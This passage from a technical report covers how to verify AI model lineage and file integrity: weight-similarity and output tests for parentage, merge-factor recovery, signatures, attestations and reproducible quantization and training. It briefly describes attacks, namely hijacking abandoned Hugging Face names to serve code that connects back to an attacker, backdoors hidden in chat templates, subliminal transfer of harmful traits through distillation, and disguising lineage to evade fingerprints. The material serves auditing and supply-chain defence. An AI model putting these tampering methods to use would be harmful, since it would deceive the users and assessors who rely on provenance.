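| Limitations | No refusal tests since B | As free text | Each uploader, for their own tests |
| Safety results | B's refusal rate, tied to B's digest | Scores, yes; a claim that they apply to Q needs an extension | B's developer |

Q's uploader could fill in only a few of these rows from personal knowledge. The company that made F1 may consider its medical data confidential, and the person who merged F1 and F2 may never have asked about it. It therefore makes more sense for each uploader to write a short record of one step and link it to the parent's record by digest. Both CycloneDX and *Model Maps* allow this.

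Standards bodies could fairly easily add a field for merge factors, and anyone with B, F1 and F2 could check the entry by repeating the arithmetic. Missing training data records are a more serious gap, because changing the format won't help if F1's uploader keeps no list of the data.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A software bill of materials is useful because packaging generally leaves the components intact. If a product contains version 2.3 of a library and that version has a flaw, the flawed code is in the product. The flaw may be harmless there, for instance because the product never calls that code, but an engineer can find the code and check. In contrast, each of M's weights is an average of one from F1 and one from F2, so an engineer cannot identify any part of the file as F1's. An assessor can use a list of M's parents to see where its behaviour might have come from,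 but not which of the parents' behaviour is still there.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. A company can usually replace a flawed library with a corrected version and leave most of the product alone. If F1 is faulty, M's uploader has to make a new merge without it, and Q's uploader has to quantize the new merge, though both steps take little compute. But if someone has fine-tuned M for a month, the only way to remove F1 may be to repeat that month's training from different weights.

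The closest equivalent to a derivative model in ordinary software is a fork, an edited copy of a program's source code. A programmer can compare a fork with the original line by line and see whether a faulty function is still there. Anyone can similarly subtract B's weights from F1's, but the result is billions of small numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal whether F1 still refuses dangerous requests.

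The comparison with software does hold for the other files in a model's repository. The CycloneDX guide lists these as contained parts, separate from the model's ancestors. One of its examples includes a Python file that defines the settings for a Qwen model. If that file has a security flaw, every repository with an identical copy has the same flaw, regardless of any changes to the weights. The comparison also partly holds for an adapter uploaded on its own, because the adapter leaves the parent's file unchanged and a user can remove it at any time. While the adapter is in use, though, the parent's test results don't cover the combination.

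## Inferring parentage from weights and outputs

When an uploader declares no parent, or the wrong one, the weights still contain evidence of the model's origin. Most fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative usually stays far closer to its parent than to any separately trained model. Researchers can now use such evidence to determine, accurately and with little compute, whether two ordinary uploads are related. Working out which model came first, or which models went into a merge, is harder because it also requires other models from the same family for comparison.

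### Whether two models are related

The simplest test is to treat each model's weights as one long list and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, ⟨X, Y⟩ / (‖X‖‖Y‖), where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖X‖ is the Euclidean length of X. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for independent random lists with millions of entries. Developers start training from random weights, so separately trained models tend to score near 0.

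*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that estimates this cosine by downloading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

However, the cosine falls towards zero if the hidden units in a layer are reordered, because the entries of the two lists no longer line up. Anyone can do this without changing the model's outputs, since each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

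Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this freedom to reorder units into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). If two models started from independent random weights, the order of the units in the first is arbitrary, so a shuffled copy should resemble the second model as much as the original does. The tester makes, for example, 99 shuffled copies and checks whether the original resembles the second model more than any copy does. For independent models, this happens by chance only one time in a hundred, whatever data the developers used. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering.

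The researchers applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test found no link between them.

Someone who shuffles the units after fine-tuning can defeat this test. Zhu and colleagues built another, which runs the same text through both models and matches units by their activity at two points in a layer. A shuffle that leaves the model's outputs unchanged should reorder the units in the same way at both points, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related. It works on models of different shapes, and it still detected the link after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It gives no exact probabilities, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked much like those of an exact test.

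Both tests need the weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a model has to compare outputs, and simple comparisons can mislead. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that, by one standard measure, its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model derives from a candidate parent. The test sends random prompts to the suspect, the candidates and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often each candidate and control gives the same next token as the suspect. It identifies a candidate as the parent only if that candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found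 80–90% of the true links.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct answers fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. Two medical models may agree simply because both are medical, and a tester without a third medical model for comparison could mistake this for descent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later ran the test on 160 declared parent-child pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test did better there, with 99.3% of its positive answers correct and 91.3% of the links found.

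Such a test might have helped Wallace and colleagues check whether Perplexity Deep Research really ran on DeepSeek-R1. But the models in the original benchmarks had at most 4 billion weights, and a research tool that puts search results into its prompts may answer quite differently from the model alone.

### Comparing models of different shapes

Ritch's Spanner uses only weights but can compare models with different widths, depths and vocabularies. It first multiplies weight matrices within each layer to get combinations that stay the same when someone reorders or rotates the internal units. It then expresses each combination as a table of relations between tokens, using only the tokens that both models share. Each layer becomes a long vector, and a model's layers together span a subspace. The distance D is the angle between the two models' subspaces:

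cos D = overlap / √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent directions in each subspace. For example, if someone deletes four of a model's 28 layers, the remaining 24 all lie within the original subspace. The cosine is then 24/√(24 × 28), or about 0.926, which gives the distance of 0.388 that Ritch measured.

To measure how well Spanner detects descent, Ritch assembled 117 models from 34 lineages with documented parents. The usual score for such tests, AUROC, is the chance that the test rates a random related pair as closer than a random unrelated pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Spanner scored 0.9994 in distinguishing 83 parent-child pairs from pairs of models made by different laboratories. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 82 of the 83. PhyloLM, an earlier method that compares sampled outputs, scored 0.912 and detected about two-thirds. When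 Ritch also counted same-laboratory pairs as unrelated unless documents linked them, Spanner's score fell to 0.9955 and its detection rate to 94%. Some of those pairs may share weights that nobody documented.

Spanner can run a full comparison of 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each in about 17 hours, for about $30 of computing, not counting downloads. The cost is low because Spanner reduces each model to a compact fingerprint once and then compares fingerprints in milliseconds. AWM, an older weight-based method, got a perfect score on its own benchmark, where Spanner scored 0.991, but AWM would take 86 days and cost about $3,700 to do the same job. At Spanner's price, fingerprinting all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face would cost around $13,000, even if each had 8 billion weights. Downloading them would be a much larger job for anyone except Hugging Face.

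### Auditing declared parents

Ritch then used Spanner to check 101 declared parents on the hub. Two models, gemma-2-2b-it-mic and Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, were as far from their declared parents as unrelated models are. The Llama result may be a false alarm. The model's name suggests that someone pruned a 1-billion-weight model to half its size, which can raise the distance even when the remaining weights come from the parent.

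Another eleven models were close to their declared parents but even closer to a different model. For eight of them, all training runs labelled FRPO, the declared parent was Qwen3-1.7B. Their distance from it was 0.287, but their distance from Qwen3-1.7B-Base was only 0.003 to 0.004. Qwen3-1.7B is the version that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, so its refusal results would be poor safety evidence about a model made from the base version.

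Ritch claims only that the weights do not confirm these labels, not that the labels are wrong. The models were not a random sample of the hub, so 2 in 101 is not an estimate of how often uploaders name an unrelated parent. If the true parent is missing from the comparison, the closest match may be a sibling or grandparent.

### Which model came first

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which is the parent. Li and colleagues address this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

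In the small family, fine-tuning changes the weights of the base model B by u₁ = F1 − B to produce F1 and by u₂ = F2 − B to produce F2. Different training runs usually push the weights in unrelated directions, so ρ, the cosine of the angle between u₁ and u₂, is close to 0.

Seen from F1, B lies in the direction −u₁ and F2 in the direction u₂ − u₁. Both directions contain −u₁, so they usually point partly the same way. With λ = ‖u₁‖/‖u₂‖, the relative size of the two changes, the cosine between them is

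(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the changes are perpendicular and equally large, the cosine is 0 when measured from B and about 0.71 when measured from F1. The rule computes the cosine from each of two candidate parents and selects the one with the lower value.

The rule gives the right answer when the cosine from F1 is greater than ρ. That is always true if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero or positive and λ is greater than ρ, neither side of the inequality is negative and squaring gives

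(λ − ρ)² > ρ²(λ² + 1 − 2λρ),

which simplifies to λ(1 − ρ²)(λ − 2ρ) > 0. Since λ and 1 − ρ² are positive, this leaves the condition ρ < λ/2. If λ is no greater than ρ, the cosine from F1 is zero or negative, so the rule fails, and the condition fails too. With equally large changes, the rule therefore works as long as ρ is below 0.5. If F1 changed only a hundredth as much as F2, ρ has to be below 0.005.

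Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness at a time, it picked the declared parent in 95.3% of 1,542 decisions, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Older rules that use the size or the distribution of the weights reached 76.9% and 74.4%. The median ρ was only about 0.0006 and the median λ was about 1, well within the condition. The failures included three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose changes were nearly identical, and a SmolLM2 fine-tune that had changed so little that some witnesses had moved about 100,000 times as far. The ground truth came from the hub's metadata and model descriptions, so the 95.3% measures agreement with the uploaders, some of whom may be wrong.

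The rule can also fail in a way that this figure does not reflect. It tends to pick the model that lies between the other two, which is the parent only if the other two are its descendants. Suppose someone fine-tunes F1 further to make a new model, G, and a tester compares B with F1 using G as the witness. F1 lies between B and G, so the rule names F1 as B's parent, when B is actually F1's parent. The tester cannot detect the error from the angles, which would be the same if F1 were the parent of both B and G.

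In their own test of chains, Li and colleagues took the base as known and ordered all five three-step chains correctly. But at least six of the 16 models they treat as bases, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, are themselves products of further training. Adding an earlier version to one of those families could produce this error.

Merges cause the same problem. M is halfway between F1 and F2, so a tester who compares M with F1 and uses F2 as the witness would conclude that M is F1's parent. Li and colleagues make no claim about links between a merge and its ingredients. They tested only whether the rule identifies a merge as a descendant of the base its ingredients share, which it did in about 96% or 97% of decisions with one witness.

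Upload dates can often show more simply which model is the parent, since a model cannot descend from one that did not yet exist. They are not conclusive, because a developer may publish a derivative before its parent.

### What went into a merge

Because most merges are weighted sums, a tester can try to recover the weights of the sum. Let y be the merged model, x₀ the shared base, and x₁ and x₂ two possible ingredients. The tester looks for factors that satisfy

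y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1.

Least squares chooses the factors that make the squared error as small as possible. Without the requirement that they sum to one, the answer is unreliable. Models that share a base often have cosines above 0.99 with each other, so very different factors fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this by replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂, which gives

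y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀).

The base now drops out of every term, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning, which usually point in quite different directions. Suppose B has weights (10, 10), F1 has (11, 10), F2 has (10, 12) and M has (10.5, 11). F1 and F2 are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting B leaves (0.5, 1) = α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, 2), so both factors are ½ and the base's factor is 0.

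The researchers tested the method on Monarch-7B, whose author had published factors of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for the three models merged into it. The fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with a factor of about −0.01 for the base model. Anyone who has the merged models could re-run the merge starting from fitted factors like these.

Even so, modelDNA labelled the result for Monarch-7B "ambiguous". The tool calls a model a merge only if a mixture of candidates removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single candidate, because an ordinary sibling fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B reached only 21.9%. It was merged using DARE, with about 40% of the changes dropped at random, which adds noise. Two of the ingredients had also changed in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.987, so their contributions were hard to separate.

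The result was clearer for NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, where the mixture removed 78% of the error. The model's author had used different proportions in different layers, and the fitted proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for one type of layer and 0.970 for the other.

The method works only if the tester lists the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the list included Monarch-7B, the fit correctly gave Monarch-7B a factor of 1.000. When the list contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the fit gave one of them a factor of 0.44. Someone could easily mistake such factors for the recipe used to build the model, but they reflect only shared ancestry.

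All of this rests on three merges. The benchmark for modelDNA's separate parentage test is also small, with 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones. Its ground truth comes from publishers' documentation, which is more trustworthy than the hub field the tool is supposed to check. The tool named the right parent in all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms. But with only 107 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hub would get about 28,000 false matches for every million comparisons of unrelated models.

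### Distillation, pruning and long retraining

Parentage is hardest to infer when a model's weights and behaviour point to different origins. The table gives Ritch's median distances. The two methods use different scales, so each figure is best compared with those for unrelated models in the same column.

| Relationship | Number of pairs | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
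| Fine-tune and parent | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Distilled student and its starting model | 11 | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 4 for Spanner, 7 for PhyloLM | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Before and after continued pretraining | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Before and after pruning and distillation | 2 | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Unrelated, same laboratory | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

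A weight test can often identify the model that a distilled student started from, but it makes the teacher appear unrelated to the student. Ritch therefore recommends testing outputs as well.

These figures give little support to that idea, though it is sensible in principle. The students' median distance from their teachers was 0.987, which is greater than the distance between unrelated models from the same laboratory. The students' starting models were slightly closer to the teachers before distillation, at 0.796. There were only seven cases and the uncertainty is wide, so a better output test may still detect teachers reliably. For now, the dependable way to identify the teacher is from a record of the training data.

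An unrecorded teacher matters most when it shares a base model with the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers, used it to generate lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that seemed to refer to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers still acquired the trait if it started from the same base model as the teacher, but generally not if it started from a different one.

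In the small family, F1 and F2 both come from B. If someone trained F2 on harmless-looking text that F1 generated, F2 could pick up a fault from F1, even though a graph of weight descent would show the two only as siblings. Filtering the text for dangerous content might not prevent this. A weight test could confirm that the two models share a base, but only a training record would show where the text came from.

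Extended further training gradually erases the resemblance between a model's weights and its parent's. Ritch measured this on two training runs of Pythia-410M, a research model with published intermediate versions. The runs started from identical weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between their weights was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 after 143,000, by which point they looked almost unrelated. Weights probably change faster at the start of training than when a developer continues training a finished model, but the median distance for continued pretraining, 1.441, is also close to the limit for unrelated models.

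The tests by Zhu and colleagues are more robust here. They detected that the mathematics model Llemma descends from Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the smaller model by distillation, and both steps make parentage harder to infer. It was the only one of the 83 children that Spanner missed, at a distance of 1.565. Zhu and colleagues still identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from by comparing the two models layer by layer. Anyone who found a serious flaw in the larger model would then know to check the smaller one.

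Adding layers can also make parentage harder to detect. modelDNA reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B because it compares layers by position, and SOLAR's developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. However, duplicating existing layers does not change the distance that Spanner computes.

### Disputes over parentage

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response to three public disputes. One began in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer. The two models' layer-by-layer results had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. This suggested that Huawei had built its model from Qwen, which Huawei denied. The group's code repository later went offline, and no neutral party was able to rerun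 the analysis.

The question of parentage remains open. A correlation of 0.927 is striking, but it reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, and the group that raised the suspicion also produced the range for unrelated models. A direct match between the weights would be much stronger evidence.

Bin Adil and Aamir report clearer outcomes for the other two disputes. In June 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, Reflection-70B's promoters presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

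In all three cases, people with the right skills happened to have time to do the analysis by hand. A standard tool would make such checks easier to repeat, but it could also lead to false accusations more quickly. modelDNA therefore reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from another, and gives no firm conclusion when the estimated probability of descent is between 50% and 90%.

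### Deliberate disguise

A developer might hide that a model descends from one with a restrictive licence or a known defect, or falsely claim that it descends from one with good safety results. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate threats in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*.

Hiding an origin is the easier of the two. Nasery and colleagues showed in 2025 that deliberate attacks can defeat fingerprints that researchers had believed robust. Most lineage tests make little allowance for such attacks. Ritch did not test Spanner against an adversary, and Li and colleagues say they have not validated their rule against deliberate tampering. Nikolić and colleagues mainly considered people who do not know how the test works. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only generated text from the suspect model, likewise assumes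 nobody has adapted that model to evade it.

Reordering or rotating a model's units to disguise its parentage is relatively easy to counter, because it does not change the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes several tests that use these values. Zhu and colleagues' test of matched activity also resists reordering, but they acknowledge that they cannot list every change that would leave a model's outputs intact.

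Falsely claiming a parent is harder when a tester has both sets of weights. To pass a direct comparison, a model's weights must be close to those of the claimed parent, and the practical way to achieve that is to start from them. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that a model descends from the claimed parent than a mismatch is that it does not. This makes the comparison more useful for checking whether a derivative comes from a well-tested model than for proving that it does not come from a defective one.

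Shang and colleagues also consider a developer passing off a grandparent as the parent, which is easier because the two often have similar weights. If Q's uploader named B as the parent, for example, comparing the weights of Q and B would confirm that they are related without showing the steps in between.

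## Proving which file it is and how it was made

Comparing weights can show that Q descends from B, but not that a downloaded copy of Q is the exact file someone tested, or that Q's uploader made it the way the model card describes. Digests and signatures almost completely settle whether the copy is the tested file. The strongest evidence of how a file was made comes from repeating the process and getting an identical file, which is often possible for quantization and much harder for fine-tuning.

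### Names, revisions and digests

Developers usually fetch a model by its repository name, which on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. The name specifies only where the software should look. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, showed that relying on the name can fail badly.

When someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could create a model with the old model's name, and every program that still used that name would get the new files. Some owners had moved their models to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirected requests to the new location, so programs kept working and nobody had a reason to update them. Registering the old account name broke the redirect and sent those requests to the new owner's model.

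The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. Both services ran it, which gave the researchers access to the environment hosting the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. A safety result that identifies its model only by name has the same weakness, because a reader could apply it to a model someone else uploaded under that name.

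A revision is more specific than a repository name because it identifies one saved state of the repository. Each Hugging Face repository keeps its history in the version-control system Git, which gives every saved state an identifier computed from its contents. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a particular identifier. If a stranger later takes over the account name, the request fails because the new repository has no such state. The hub also accepts branch names such as "main", but these don't give the same protection because they move to the newest version whenever the owner changes something.

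A file's digest is the same wherever the file is stored. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined a 2-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The file was byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names. A third upload had a different file digest but exactly the same weights. Patodiya found that copy by comparing the tensors, the individual blocks of weights, and ignoring their order and the descriptive data around them. A tensor digest, computed only from the names, shapes and values of the tensors, would therefore be useful in a record.

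| What happens | Repository name | Revision | Digest of weight file | Tensor digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner replaces the weights | Same | New | New | New |
| The owner edits a chat template kept in a separate file | Same | New | Same | Same |
| The owner edits a chat template inside a GGUF file | Same | New | New | Same |
| Someone uploads an exact copy to another account | New | New | Same | Same |
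| Someone reorders the hidden units and uploads the result | New | New | New | New |

### The same weights with another template

Two files with identical weights can behave very differently. Patodiya tested two community versions of deepseek-coder-6.7B that came without a chat template, so the software used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the model's own template, they solved 98 and 101.

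Safety results also depend on the template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilled models were easier to attack than the models they started from, and that the difference varied with the chat format at test time. A template can also be malicious, because it is a small program that can react to particular words. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that altering only the template can give a model behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal. They counted 3,130 distinct templates among the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

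Whether two such files count as the same model depends on which evidence is being carried over. In a tampering evaluation, the testers assume that an attacker can use any template, so the tensor digest is the right identifier. A refusal rate depends on the weights, template, tokenizer and default settings together, so it needs a digest that covers all of them. Recording both digests also avoids false alarms, because a harmless correction to the template inside a GGUF file changes the file's digest, just as new weights would, but leaves the tensor digest unchanged.

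### Different bytes with the same function

Reordering a model's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, as the previous section explained, but gives it a new digest. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sets out the algebra for a feed-forward layer, which computes

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

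W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = FF(x),

because PᵀP is the identity. A layer with just ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings. If the units all differ, each ordering has its own digest.

B's safety results would apply to a reordered copy of B, apart from tiny rounding differences. Whoever made the copy can prove that it is a reordering of B by publishing P, which lets an assessor undo the reordering and check that the result has B's tensor digest. Without P, the assessor first has to match the copy's units to B's, for instance with the methods of Zhu and colleagues. There is no practical general test for whether two large networks compute the same function.

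### What a signature proves

Anyone who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the digest posted next to it. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the digest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program lists every file in the model with its digest, then signs the list, so one signature can cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and template. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

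A publisher that signs with an ordinary long-lived key has to keep it secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using temporary keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. Sigstore also records the signing in a public, append-only log, so the publisher can look for signatures that someone else made in its name.

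NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that automatically signed models under the uploader's account during upload. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release. They more often sign only some files, such as the weights, which leaves anyone free to change the template.

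A valid signature proves that someone in control of a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes. The bytes may still be unsafe, and the signer may have lied about their origin. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a doctored file, just as an honest one can sign a faithful conversion. The laboratory's signature on B and the uploader's signature on Q can both be valid even if Q was not made from B.

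### Signed claims about how a file was made

An attestation adds a claim to the signature. In the widely used in-toto format, each statement contains a subject (a file identified by its digest) and a typed claim about it. Q's uploader could sign a statement that a named version of a converter, run with listed settings, produced the file with Q's digest from the file with M's digest. The format can also carry other claims, including evaluation results.

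SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a standard claim of this kind for software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the claim covers who ran the build, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of all inputs. SLSA also grades how far the claim can be trusted. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. At higher levels, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, and at the top level the service isolates each build so that the developer can't forge the result. If a hub ran the quantization of M itself and signed the record, a reader would have to trust the hub instead of an anonymous uploader.

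Liu and Tsai note that SLSA's general-purpose fields could hold a quantizer's calibration data and build environment, but nothing requires anyone to fill them in. Even when a careful service provides a complete record, the reader still has to believe the signer.

### Rebuilding the file

Reproducible builds remove the need for that trust. The publisher gives the source, tools and settings precisely enough for anyone to repeat the build and compare the bits. If people working independently all produce the published file, nobody inserted anything during the build. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a free operating system, where more than 96% of packages in one release passed this test. Most failures in ordinary software come from incidental details such as timestamps and folder names, which developers can remove or fix.

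Format conversion comes closest to this ideal. Liu and Tsai converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct weights with the same converter version that a third-party uploader had used, and reproduced the uploader's 16-bit file bit for bit. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata. They checked only this model.

Quantization is also deterministic on a single machine. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of format, computer and build ten times each, and each combination produced the same file every time. But three of the four formats produced different files on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with a different kind of processor. The Apple build computed a·b + c as a single operation with one rounding, while the Linux build rounded after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two candidate step sizes were almost equally good for a block of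 weights, this difference could change which one was selected. Turning off the combined operation with a single compiler setting made the files for all four formats identical on both machines. The setting had no measurable effect on quality; perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without it.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none documented the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used to make its files. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Only 19 repositories gave the version of the quantization software. The source weights and any calibration file were available for between 111 and 148 of the repositories, depending on how strictly one counts.

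The missing information is often small enough to reconstruct. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories by one uploader, using what the model cards disclosed. Only one matched the published file. The label "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mixture of precisions for different tensors, but this uploader had often used a custom mixture, which can be read from the published file. Once Liu and Tsai supplied the actual mixture and used a suitable compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched exactly. The eighth was made with an older version of the software that tailored its code to the processor it ran on, and they could not reproduce it in any environment they tried.

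Calibrated quantization also needs a calibration file, computed from sample text, to decide which rounding errors matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute an uploader's calibration file from the same text with the same software version, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet the differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. An uploader therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just link to the text, and record the file's digest.

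Merging should be easier to reproduce than any of this, although Liu and Tsai did not test it. Each weight in M is the average of two numbers, so anyone with F1, F2, the factors, the number format and the order of operations should get the same bits. Reproducing a DARE merge also requires the random seed and the version of the random-number generator, since both determine which changes the program drops. Approximate factors, such as those modelDNA recovered for Monarch-7B, would give a similar model with a different digest.

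### Why fine-tuning rarely gives the same bits

Computers store most model weights and gradients with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With 32-bit arithmetic,

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0.

Near 10⁸, the numbers that a 32-bit format can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds −10⁸ + 1 to −10⁸.

At each training step, a graphics processor computes each gradient by adding up a very large number of terms, splitting the sum among many parallel threads. In some programs, each thread adds its share as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from one run to the next. In others, the order is fixed on one machine but changes with the batch size, the processor model or the number of processors.

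The training rule W ← W − η∇L then carries any difference between two runs into the next step. If the gradient ∇L differs in its last digit at step one, the weights differ slightly too, and so does the gradient at step two. After thousands of steps, two runs on the same data usually produce different files, even when both are carried out honestly. The resulting models may behave much alike, but comparing the files' digests can't show that.

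Rounding also affects test results for an unchanged model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points when only the batch size and processors changed. A digest match guarantees the same weights but not the same test results, so evaluators should also record the hardware and settings they used.

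### What deterministic training costs

Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the order of every sum, but this leaves some of the hardware waiting its turn. *DASH* (2026) reports the slowdown for the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients for the part of a model that relates words to one another. Making this step deterministic can lower its throughput by up to 37.9%, so that it takes about 1.6 times as long. A whole training run slows down less because it includes much other work. DASH's scheduling makes the deterministic step up to 1.28 times faster than before.

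Making a model's outputs reproducible slows some programs much more than others. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but lost about 61.5% of its throughput. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) reports losing only 2–5% on matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models. That figure comes from the system's own developers and, like the Qwen3-8B figures, applies to running a model, not training it.

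Some large developers already accept the drawbacks of deterministic training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) reports 4-bit training that produces identical bits across different platforms and different ways of dividing the work among processors. Developers can therefore choose to make training exactly repeatable, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes B with default settings has probably not done so.

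An auditor who repeats a deterministic run also has to pay for the computing. That is cheap for a fine-tune that takes two processors 17 hours, like the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but hardly realistic for one that cost a million dollars. The auditor needs the training data too, which the company behind F1 may refuse to share.

### Proofs of training and secure hardware

Recording rounding decisions can reduce the hardware problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and logs how values near a rounding boundary were rounded. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor can then follow the same decisions. The method exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, with 117 million weights, but the auditor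 still had to see the data and redo the computation.

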